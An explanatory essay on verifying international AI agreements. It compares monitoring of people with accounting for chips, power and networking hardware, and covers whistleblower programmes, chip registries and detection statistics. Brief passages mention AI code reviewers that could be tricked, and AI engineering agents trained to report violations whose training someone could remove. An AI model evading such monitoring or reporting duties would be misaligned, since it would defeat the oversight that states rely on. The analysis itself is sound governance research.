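# Monitoring digital AI infrastructure rather than people: verifying chips, power and networking hardware

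## What has to be verified, and the argument for watching machines

Verification lets each side of an international agreement check whether the others are keeping to it. Arms-control treaties have relied on satellite photographs and visiting inspectors, and since about 2023 a small group of researchers has been working out an equivalent for artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose two rival states agree not to widely deploy a powerful new AI model before testing whether it helps people build weapons of mass destruction. Each will want to know that the other is running the tests and not developing a second, untested model somewhere else. They could watch the people who build AI systems, the data and programs those people use, or the machines that do the computing.

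Harack, Trager and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report. Both states would be better off if both held back, but neither wants to hold back alone, so restraint lasts only if each can detect cheating and respond to it. States agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after solving the problem of verification, which took decades. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Harack and colleagues expect that states may want much more certainty about AI because of its potential strategic value.

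The need for verification became pressing in 2026. In September the leaders of several AI companies called for slower development. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reported that nearly 1,400 employees of such companies had signed a statement asking for tools to pace it, but that the science of verification was still "nascent" and Beijing rejected the idea of slowing down. The United States and China have since agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). They have also agreed to human control of major military decisions, though *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how that would work.

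### Declared and undeclared computing

The literature borrows the terms Prover and Verifier from computer security. The Prover tries to show that it is keeping to an agreement, and the Verifier checks. In a treaty between two states, each state usually plays both roles. The process starts with a declaration, in which the Prover states what hardware it has, where it is and what it is used for.

The hardware is mostly AI chips, which are processors specialised for AI calculations. A cluster is a large number of AI chips with fast connections between them, so that they can work on one task. A data centre is a facility that houses one or more clusters. Training creates an AI model through a long calculation in which the chips adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to fit a large body of data. Inference is running a finished model to do work, such as answering a question. A workload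 is any training or inference job.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, breaks the Verifier's task into parts. The Prover must describe its declared computing accurately, and that computing must obey the rule, since a forbidden workload is a violation even if it is declared honestly. The data centres the Verifier knows about must do no undeclared large-scale work. And the Prover must not be hiding other data centres or large, scattered collections of chips. If all of this holds, every large-scale use of AI chips complies with the agreement.

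"Large-scale" here means work that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. Baker and colleagues set the limit there because a lower limit would require the Verifier to monitor smaller computing facilities and even consumer hardware. Methods that rely on sampling and approximation might also fail to distinguish a small violation from statistical noise.

Some agreements need only part of this. A cap on the computing power a state may own does not restrict how that power is used, so the Verifier only has to collect declarations of ownership and look for undeclared clusters. If a company promises to serve its customers with a particular model and not a cheaper one, the Verifier only has to check that the declared work is genuine. A ban on some kind of training is harder to verify, because it covers everything the Prover's chips might have done.

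When an agreement needs all the checks, the weakest one matters most, because a Prover that wants to cheat will choose the route on which it is least likely to be caught. The scheme's overall chance of detection is therefore roughly the lowest chance among its parts. If a Verifier would catch 95% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, the scheme would catch about 20% of determined cheats. This estimate does not cover a Prover that splits the forbidden work between a known site and a hidden one. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limits for declared and undeclared computing each at half the limit for the agreement as a whole.

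### Negative claims and finite inputs

"Our known data centres do nothing else" and "we have no other data centres" assert that something is not happening or does not exist, and such negative claims are much harder to prove than positive ones. A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it. Harack and colleagues give the example of nuclear weapons, where the established way to prove possession is to detonate one. To show that it has no secret laboratory, a state would have to open every place where one could be and persuade the Verifier that the list of places was complete.

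Declarations help with this. If a state must declare all its sites, an undeclared site is itself a violation, so the Verifier does not need to learn what goes on inside it. Satellites and intelligence agencies can search for undeclared sites without the Prover's help. It also helps if the forbidden activity requires an input whose total quantity is known and limited. If a state has *N* chips and the Verifier has accounted for *A* of them, at most *N* − *A* chips are free to do anything else.

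If a hypothetical state has one million AI chips and the Verifier accounts for 980,000, at most 20,000 can be in secret use. That is still enough for a large-scale project as Baker and colleagues define it, so a 2% gap would be too wide. To rule out such a project, the Verifier would have to narrow the gap to a few thousand chips, well under 1% of the total. States could also set the threshold for a large-scale project higher. Baker and colleagues mention hundreds of thousands of chips as a possibility, since the leading developers were already near that scale in early 2025. The 20,000 unaccounted-for chips would then fall well below the threshold.

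The subtraction also works inside a known data centre, because a given set of chips can do only a limited amount of calculation in a month. Checking that the declared workloads add up to that amount is called compute accounting.

All of this depends on knowing *N*, and a state can make that figure wrong by producing chips in secret. Harack and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think that finite resources still help, because the money and skilled staff that a country puts into its known chip factories are not available for secret ones. A Verifier can therefore estimate roughly how large the secret production might be, though this gives weaker assurance than a count.

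### People, data, algorithms and hardware

AI developers need data to train on, algorithms that turn the data into a model, hardware to run the calculations, and people to organise the rest. Baker and colleagues compare these inputs, along with electricity and water, by how specialised they are to large-scale AI and how much physical space they take up. A Verifier has to look into less unrelated activity when an input is more specialised, and inputs that take up more space are harder to hide.

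| Input | Specialised to large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Cooling water | No | Varies |

Only AI chips do well on both criteria. Data takes up little room, and its owner can hardly prove that no second copy exists. Algorithms are just as easy to copy and are among a company's most closely guarded secrets. Controlling them would also mean controlling the people who know them, whose loyalties and private contacts no outsider can fully trace. Power infrastructure is bulky enough, but electricity has countless uses besides AI, although AI data centres draw an unusual amount of it for their size.

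The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists five properties that make hardware a good place to check: it is necessary, detectable, excludable (a supplier can refuse to provide it), quantifiable and concentrated in few hands. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats three of these, but leaves out necessity and treats concentration as temporary. Hardware does have all five properties, though most come with a qualification.

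Nobody can train or run a model without hardware. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the computing used to train the most advanced models doubled about every six months over the preceding decade. But algorithms also improve, so any given capability requires fewer chips over time. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot keep a fixed level of capability out of reach indefinitely. They see its role as overseeing the newest and most powerful systems, so that states understand what those systems can do and prepare defences before the capabilities spread.

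AI infrastructure is detectable because it is large. Harack and colleagues contrast AI with cyber weapons, which a programmer in any country can write on a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary equipment, whereas training even a middling AI system cost at least tens of millions of dollars when they wrote. But a developer need not put all its chips in one place. Google has trained models across several data centres, and Harack and colleagues assume, to be safe, that anyone can do this with little loss of efficiency. A Verifier therefore has to look for many modest buildings as well as a few enormous ones.

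Excludability lets a government enforce rules by withholding chips from a violator, which it cannot do with a file that the violator has already copied. This barrier has gaps, because a developer that cannot buy chips may rent them in another country, and the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Quantity is the least controversial of the five, since an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second.

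The concentration of the chip supply chain is the property most likely to fade. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the lithography machines for cutting-edge chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a handful of governments could set up a system of control. Ansari warns that this opportunity is shrinking. The mechanisms a treaty would most need, such as meters inside the chips, are also the least mature. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough chips have them. If those estimates are right, the mechanisms could arrive after the supply chain has spread out.

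### The transparency-security trade-off

The evidence a Prover gives to show compliance can also reveal secrets that a rival could exploit. This problem is called the transparency-security trade-off. For example, inspectors who visit a military base to count nuclear weapons may notice weaknesses in its defences. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the security apparatus protecting his regime.

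Harack and colleagues argue that how severe the trade-off is depends on how sensitive the information is, how much a check reveals beyond compliance itself, and what the rival's intelligence services already know. A check that reported only "compliant" or "not compliant" might involve no trade-off. This is a reason to prefer instruments to people, since engineers can build a device to report one quantity, while an employee in an interview may reveal a lot that has nothing to do with the agreement.

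AI companies' most sensitive information is their model weights and algorithms. A full declaration of how a company uses its chips would contain both, so Baker and colleagues want the checks to run on systems that hide the content from the Verifier. They consider declarations of ownership less sensitive. Harack and colleagues are more worried about these, because armed forces that come to depend on AI chips will not want an adversary to know where the chips are. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases despite the same danger. That precedent suggests rivals can accept the risk when they want an agreement badly enough, though it does not show that they will.

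### Three premises and a conclusion

The most direct statement of the case for watching machines comes at the end of an appendix in which Harack and colleagues discuss controls on personnel. They consider using AI systems to monitor key employees continuously, and find two faults with the idea. The Prover would still have to show that nobody outside the monitored group could break the agreement, and the records would be an extraordinarily valuable target for spies. They then ask whether the effort would be better spent on digital systems, for reasons that amount to the following argument:

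1. Accounting for all cutting-edge AI hardware is easy compared with accounting for every person who could know a particular fact.
2. Much of the equipment that AI depends on, such as power and networking hardware, is very simple compared with a human being.
3. Processors and software are open-ended, but rules can make them simpler in some respects.
4. Therefore Verifiers have more to gain from monitoring digital systems than from monitoring people.

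The argument is that hardware is easier to monitor than people, so it could hold even if chips were hard to count. A reader can therefore accept it and still doubt that monitoring hardware would give two hostile states enough confidence to sign an agreement. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that rules on data-centre computing were not yet verifiable, but that a few years of serious effort could probably change that. Among the experts the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted about verification mechanisms built into hardware, the most optimistic expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

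The premises also differ in how much they help the Verifier. If hardware is easy to account for, that mainly helps against hidden data centres. A Verifier could know where every chip is without knowing what it is computing, because the same chip can train a forbidden model one week and forecast the weather the next. Power and network equipment is simpler and so easier to inspect, but it can provide only indirect evidence of what the chips are computing. To confirm that the declared workload is the one running, the Verifier must either trust something about the processors and software or check their work from outside. On this point Harack and colleagues are most cautious, claiming only that rules can impose "some forms of simplicity".

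## Why people are hard to account for, and what they can still tell a verifier

Every large AI project depends on people who know what it is doing, and a Verifier can try to use what they know. An agreement can restrict their activities, let the Verifier question them, or protect those who report a violation. Intelligence agencies can also seek out informants without the Prover's permission. These methods are old and need little new technology. Their weakness is that a state has far more influence over its own people than a foreign Verifier does.

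### Controls on personnel

Harack and colleagues describe several ways a state could control people with sensitive knowledge. It can vet recruits and forbid them second jobs. It can limit where they live and travel and whom they meet, as the United States did with Manhattan Project scientists. It can also dictate which devices and software they use, and pass laws against sharing secrets.

Under an AI agreement, the Prover would have to convince a rival that such controls were in force, which the United States did not have to do when it used them to protect its own secrets. The Verifier would see the written rules and perhaps records of how managers apply them. But Harack and colleagues point out that a state could hand over all of this and still secretly steer its staff through loyalty tests and threats. A state that isn't doing this has no obvious way to show it. Even honest evidence can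 be risky to give, since a record of where key people live and work is useful to an enemy.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a milder approach. This draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban research towards AI far more capable than humans. Verifiers could track the employment of researchers who used to work on banned topics, and American and Chinese auditors could be stationed in high-risk organisations. The precedent for tracking employment is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. A verifier would see from employment records that a known expert had left for an unexplained post, but a state could get round this by giving the expert a plausible job on paper.

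### Why the list of people stays incomplete

All these controls apply only to people whom somebody has put on a list. Knowledge, unlike a chip, is copied whenever one person explains something to another. No factory record shows how many people know a training method, so the Verifier cannot work out how many it has yet to check.

The size of the list also depends on what counts as relevant knowledge. Scher and colleagues give rough estimates for several groups:

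| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People critical to developing the most advanced models | Hundreds |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The first two groups are small enough for a Verifier to interview everyone in them. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers tens of thousands of people a reasonable overall estimate, and argues that the number worth monitoring is limited as long as humans do most of the research. That is a fair reason not to treat the task as hopeless. But these estimates count people who are visible because they work for known companies or attend conferences. A government planning a secret project could recruit engineers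 who have done neither.

Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A complete list of human experts could then leave out most of the workforce, and software is trivial to copy and harder to find than a human researcher. But intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people.

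### Using AI to watch staff, and the cost to liberty

Constant AI monitoring of key employees would not make the list of them complete. Suppose an AI system watched 500 listed researchers and judged every one correctly. If the state gave the forbidden work to 50 other people, the system would still report full compliance, because the 500 it watched would all be complying.

The risk of espionage would also be hard to avoid, because the system would need access to researchers' code, messages and meetings. Harack and colleagues therefore doubt that continuous monitoring could ever overcome the transparency-security trade-off. Scher suggests narrower versions, such as monitoring software on work devices and AI reviewers that read a company's code but report only signs of banned research. Many companies already run similar software to prevent leaks. These versions would expose less, but somebody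 would have to confirm that the reviewer received all the relevant code and that nobody had tricked it. A researcher could also work on an undeclared computer.

The burden would fall mostly on people who have broken no rules. They might lose the freedom to travel, change jobs or meet colleagues abroad, and continuous monitoring could intrude on their private lives. The draft treaty would also forbid teaching or publishing prohibited research, and Scher thinks penalties could plausibly include prison. Harack and colleagues expect extreme limits on personal liberty to be politically difficult in liberal countries. A government that already watches its citizens closely would give up less by accepting such limits.

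Scher and colleagues concede that authoritarian governments could misuse the tracking of researchers. They reply that without an agreement, one to ten people might control superintelligence, which would be a far greater threat to freedom. They also suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards. Their reply is persuasive to readers who share that forecast and want a ban, but it does much less to justify tracking researchers to enforce a modest rule, such as a duty to test models before release.

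### Interviews

Interviews burden people less than permanent controls do. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit, and International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors may interview nuclear operators. The Verifier can compare the answers people are willing to give with one another and with the Prover's declaration. Colluding staff may contradict each other or reveal something by accident.

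An interview is useful only if the person knows something relevant and either wants to reveal it or fails to hide it. An agreement can oblige staff to tell the truth, but that gives the Verifier little reason to believe them. Harack and colleagues note that the Prover can usually keep most witnesses to a violation away from the interviewers and make sure the rest are loyal. The Prover could also put forward people who know nothing, whose honest denials would sound much like well-rehearsed lies.

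*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes holding interviews in neutral places and guaranteeing participants' safety. The later draft treaty allows a researcher's home state to oversee the interview and prevent misconduct. That protects the researcher from foreign inspectors but could also put a representative of the Prover in the room when the researcher might want to speak freely.

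Reliable lie detection would make people's statements more useful to a verifier, but it does not yet exist. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their personnel, although Scher notes that scientists have not established that these tests are reliable for screening. He would still fund research into lie detection, since investigators could use even a weak signal to decide where to look. Baker and colleagues agree that better lie detection could make interviews more robust, but they do not recommend developing it, because it could be abused.

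Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to a narrow set of agreed questions to protect unrelated secrets, though staff can prepare more easily for questions they expect. Harack and colleagues doubt that states would accept a robust system of interviews when the stakes are high. They think talking to people across an organisation could be more than enough when the stakes are low, because a state is unlikely to go to great lengths to hide a minor violation.

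### Whistleblower programmes

A whistleblower deliberately tells the Verifier about a violation. Many countries already encourage this in other fields. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2016 case in which three people revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of customers' money a day. Merrill Lynch settled for $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

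Those informants were reporting a company to its own government. Someone who reports a government to a foreign rival is in much greater danger, and may not even be able to send a message. Baker and colleagues point out that ordinary tools for secure communication do not help a person who is under video surveillance or whose computer has been compromised. They propose the following safeguards:

- The Prover regularly sends relevant employees to a nearby building that the Verifier has secured. Every visit lasts equally long, so whistleblowers do not stand out.
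- Employees check the parts of the Prover's declaration that concern their own work. They read it on a supervised computer whose screen neither side's representative can see. The Verifier takes away only a short code that confirms the declaration is the same one it received elsewhere.
- Whistleblowers can receive money, asylum or refugee status. The Verifier pays only after confirming an allegation independently, which discourages false ones.
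- Both sides agree in advance what employees may disclose. They may describe a violation, but may not hand over models, data or code except through a system that keeps the content confidential.

The second safeguard matters because an employee may not know about a violation. An engineer who spent March training one model might notice that the declaration lists different work for the same chips that month, even if the engineer never saw any forbidden work.

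The Prover could send the wrong people. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the names against publications and social media, confirming that the number of staff is normal for the work, and testing whether visitors have the knowledge their jobs require. Impostors could also reveal the deception. Some of the largest suppliers have around 100,000 employees, too many for everyone to visit regularly, so the programme would have to focus on the most relevant staff.

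Harack and colleagues consider a similar scheme in which each visitor gives a single yes-or-no answer, and the organisers combine the answers before either side sees them. This reveals almost nothing beyond whether the state is complying, but a "yes" would not tell the Verifier where to look. The state can still hide a violation from everyone in the programme, choose loyal participants, or threaten their families. Equal-length visits make it harder to identify a whistleblower, but they do not help if the government threatens to punish the whole group.

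### How numbers and loyalty affect the odds

A simple calculation shows why the number and loyalty of insiders matter so much. Suppose *n* people know about a violation, and each has the same probability *p* of reporting it before the project is finished. If their decisions are independent, the probability that nobody reports is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the probability of at least one report is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

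The values below are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p* for a secret AI project.

| | Each reports with probability 1% | Each reports with probability 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 insiders | 87% | 18% |
| 20 insiders | 18% | 2% |

With 200 ordinary insiders, the Verifier will probably hear from someone, even though each person is very unlikely to speak. If a state cuts the group to 20 hand-picked people, the chance of hearing from anyone falls to 2%. The smaller number of insiders and their greater loyalty contribute about equally to the fall.

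One report may not be enough to act on, because it could be mistaken or malicious. If the Verifier waits for a second person to report, the chance of success with 200 ordinary insiders falls from 87% to about 60%. With 20 hand-picked insiders, it is about 0.02%.

Independence is the least realistic assumption. Colleagues go through the same vetting and hear the same threats, and the arrest of one may silence all the others. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the state has frightened everyone into silence, and otherwise each person has a 2% chance of reporting. Each person's overall chance of reporting is still 1%, but the chance of at least one report among 200 people is only 49%. Adding more insiders cannot raise it above 50%, because in half the cases nobody will talk.

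Real projects have been closer to the large group. In papers on prominent AI models, Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many other people, such as data-centre staff, who could report some violations. But the companies were not trying to hide that their projects existed. A government trying to hide a project would use fewer people and tell each of them less, and AI systems could take over some of the work.

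### Intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers without the Prover's consent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests they could watch a rival's AI researchers for changes in behaviour that point to a secret project. Agencies have helped uncover undeclared nuclear facilities, including the suspected reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from intelligence agencies.

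The Prover can defend itself with good counterintelligence, and the Verifier may not know how good it is. Harack and colleagues warn that a state can lose access when a rival changes its security practices, and that two states may not have equal insight into each other's projects. A state that finds a violation may keep quiet because publishing the evidence could expose the source. Countries with weak agencies also cannot check what stronger ones tell them. Baker and colleagues argue, however, that in an agreement between the United States and China, a third country could rely on each of the two to watch the other out of self-interest.

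### How much weight the evidence can bear

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, three of which are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The others rely on security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept network traffic, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. Baker and colleagues think any one layer could verify compliance by itself if fully implemented. They expect the personnel layers to be ready soonest because the technical ones still need substantial research. Scher and Thiergart are even more optimistic, rating whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year and likely to be effective.

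Harack and colleagues give this evidence a smaller role. They assume whistleblowers can help in open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not in armed forces or secret government projects. They accept intelligence as a parallel source that can expose false declarations and deter cheating, but for regulating AI they want the main assurance to come from checks in which the Prover cooperates.

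The two positions are fairly close. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three personnel layers unclear, and they doubt that rewards and protection would overcome a major state effort to divide up knowledge and secure loyalty. The remaining dispute is over how few people a state needs for a large violation. If it needs hundreds, the personnel layers are strong and also protect the technical ones. A hardware specialist told Baker and colleagues that a change to an existing chip design normally needs several layers of approval and becomes known to many people at the manufacturer. If a few dozen loyal people and a large number of AI agents are enough, Harack and colleagues are right not to rely mainly on the personnel layers. The spread of automation favours their view, although Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could train AI agents that do engineering work to report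 violations. Someone would then have to remove that training, and that person could become a whistleblower.

Some violations leave a Verifier with little evidence except what people can tell it. Scher cites an analysis of the new algorithms used in the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had created about half of them with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 AI chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. An agreement that restricted research as well as large-scale computing would therefore have to rely much more on informants and interviews.

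### Finding hidden sites

People can also help a Verifier find large sites that a state has not declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that hiding a facility as powerful as 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but that a Verifier still could not rule one out with full confidence. It recommends whistleblower programmes to complement other ways of searching.

A hidden data centre needs many people who are not AI researchers. Baker and colleagues list construction and maintenance workers, security guards, suppliers of chips and energy, and staff who handle contracts and payments. Many of these jobs would remain even if AI systems did all the research. Wasil and colleagues add that local residents may notice something suspicious. Attempts to hide the building can also bring in more people. A state that put its data centre underwater to escape satellites might have to hire one of the few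 companies that know how to do this, whose employees would then know about the site. An electricity meter in a declared data centre measures only the power used there, but a builder or a neighbour can lead the Verifier to an undeclared site.

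## Counting the world's AI chips from factory to scrapping

Companies that make AI chips have commercial reasons to know how many they have produced. A complete count must also follow each chip through assembly, sale, use and resale until it is destroyed. The early steps are much easier to monitor than the later ones.

### From lithography machine to server

A chip begins as a pattern that a lithography machine prints on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Only ASML makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Each wafer carries dozens of copies of the processor, called dies, which the factory tests and cuts apart. TSMC makes most AI chips with its five-nanometre family of processes, which probably only two or three plants can run.

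The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. A packaging plant then mounts the dies and memory stacks on a shared base, usually with a TSMC process called CoWoS. This step produces a finished AI chip, so it is a natural point to give each chip an identity and open a record for it.

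After packaging, many more companies handle the chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware, cites an estimate that complete H100 servers brought in only about 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2023. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembled or sold the rest. Their customers include cloud companies, universities and brokers, who may resell the servers.

| Step | Who does it | What a Verifier could count |
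|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Machines delivered, moved and scrapped |
| Processor dies | Mainly TSMC; SMIC in China | Wafers processed, working dies, rejected dies |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three main firms | Memory stacks made, and their buyers |
| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | Finished chips, by serial number |
| Server assembly | Many firms | Chips received, servers shipped |
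| Sale and resale | Cloud companies, brokers and others | Transfers between owners |
| Scrapping | Owners and recyclers | Chips destroyed in front of an inspector |

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, far more than this table shows. A Verifier needs to track only the few steps that every chip must pass through. But Liu and Turobov also found that national AI policies tend to name familiar end products and overlook packaging and networking hardware, so some governments may have paid little attention to the steps where counting would work best.

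Counts from different steps can be checked against each other. For one dataset, Epoch AI works backwards from chip sales to the processor wafers, CoWoS wafers and HBM that those chips must have required, then compares the result with estimated supply. A Verifier with access to the factories could do the same with real production records.

Suppose a factory processes 100,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, and 80% of the dies work. That makes 4.8 million good dies, enough for 2.4 million chips of a design that uses two dies. If the factory falsely declares that only 75% work, 150,000 chips go unrecorded. Records of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could expose the lie, because the packaging plant would have used more of it than the declared chips contain. Inspectors could also keep or destroy the rejected dies so that nobody can package them later.

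### How many chips there are

No government or company publishes a worldwide count of AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database is the most detailed public substitute. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak rate of 8-bit calculation with that of Nvidia's H100. One Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3. The comparison uses the chips' specifications, and real performance can differ.

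Epoch AI estimates that the main designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, over half of them in that year alone. For Nvidia and AMD it divides revenue by estimated prices. For Huawei it combines the estimates of outside analysts. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives these figures for the last quarter of 2025:

| Maker | H100-equivalents shipped | Share of the five |
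|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 66% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

Epoch AI's figures are less exact than they look. Most of its 90% ranges run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to about 1.5 times that estimate. Epoch also leaves out designers such as Meta, Microsoft and Intel, which it thinks account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

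Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the computing power the AI chip industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in its third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

The current total is less certain, since estimates based on public figures differ by about 11 million H100-equivalents. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large data centres accounted for about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27% of deployed AI computing power, which implies a total of about 44 million. Extending the 2025 total at the recent growth rate gives about 33 million by mid-2026. The 12 million may include some capacity still under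 construction, which could explain part of the gap.

Estimates by country depend on what the estimator means by a country's chips:

- Customs records and domestic production suggest that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI.
- Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. This excludes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Five American companies owned over 70%.
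- ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both smuggled and rented computing, and arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about 14% of Epoch's 20 million.

An agreement would have to settle whether rented chips count against the state where they stand or the state whose companies use them.

Companies' own disclosures show that outside estimates can be far off. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but Amazon later disclosed just over 1.4 million. Epoch's model estimated 2.54 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, while Nvidia's figures implied 3 million. Nvidia's chief executive had spoken of 6 million because he counted the two dies in each chip separately. If a treaty did not define "chip", this difference in counting could produce a 100% error even if everyone reported honestly.

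Chip makers evidently have more exact counts than Epoch's estimates. The Chinese designer Cambricon stated in its annual report that it produced 127,673 units in 2025 and sold 117,436. An agreement that gave inspectors access to such records would remove most of Epoch's uncertainty, but the Verifier would still have to check whether the records were true.

### A registry and a chain of custody

A chip registry is a database with an entry for every chip. Each entry would record the chip's serial number, model, date and place of manufacture, current owner and location, and whether it is in use, in storage, in transit or destroyed. The packaging plant would create the entry. Server builders, sellers, buyers and data-centre operators would update it, and an inspector would close it after watching the chip being destroyed.

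The sequence of entries forms a chain of custody, a checked record of where the chip has been. The record is most useful if both parties to a transfer report it separately. If a seller reports shipping 5,000 chips and the buyer reports receiving 4,000, the Verifier can investigate that transfer.

Comparing countries' customs statistics can already reveal possible chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with over $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, so the mismatch is worth investigating but doesn't prove smuggling. A registry with serial numbers would show which chips were missing from one side's records.

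Random checks can expose false entries without an inspection of every chip. If *N* entries include *F* false ones, and an inspector who always recognises a false entry checks *n* at random, the probability of finding at least one is approximately

*P* = 1 − (1 − *F*/*N*)^*n*.

If the registry lists 9.2 million chips as in service but 300,000 of them are elsewhere, checking 100 entries gives an inspector a 96% chance of finding at least one false entry. If only 3,000 are false, the inspector needs about 10,000 checks for the same chance. Checking entries cannot reveal a chip that has no entry. To find unlisted chips, inspectors must also pick some from the racks and look for them in the registry, which they can do only in buildings they can enter. The next section covers how to identify a chip on site.

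A single visit is also not enough. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes a broker whose $120 million order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check the installation. Epoch still lists the 2,400 chips involved among those allegedly smuggled. Owners can move chips after an inspector leaves, so a Verifier would have to return at unpredictable times or fit seals that show whether anyone has removed a server.

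### The balance and its error

Once the registry is running, the Verifier can calculate how many chips are missing:

unaccounted = produced − verified in service − verified destroyed.

Chips in storage or on their way to a customer belong in the middle term if the Verifier has checked them. If factories have produced 10 million chips, and the Verifier has confirmed that 9.2 million are in service and 500,000 have been destroyed, then 300,000 are unaccounted for.

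These chips could make a very large cluster if each is as powerful as an H100. The world's largest AI data centre held about 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI used about 386,000 for all its research and services at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

But the production figure may be 3% too high, in which case the factories made only 9.7 million chips and the Verifier has found them all.

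Statistics can help the Verifier decide between these explanations. If the errors in the three figures are independent, the standard error of the result (the typical size of a chance error) is

*σ* = √(*σ*ₚ² + *σ*ₛ² + *σ*_d²),

where the three terms are the standard errors of the figures for production, service and destruction. Suppose these are 3% of production, 0.5% of the chips in service and 2% of those destroyed. The combined error is then about 304,000 chips, and honest mistakes would produce a gap of 300,000 or more about one time in six. If the Verifier can reduce the production error to 1%, the combined error falls to about 111,000, and an honest Prover would show such a gap only about once in 300 cases.

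To detect 95% of real gaps of a given size, with false alarms in 5% of honest cases, the standard error must be no more than about 30% of the gap. Detecting 300,000 missing chips out of 10 million therefore requires an error below 1% of production. Detecting 5,000 missing chips, enough for a project near Baker and colleagues' lower limit for large-scale work, requires an error of no more than about 0.015%. Estimates based on revenue will never be that precise, but a registry of individual chips might be.

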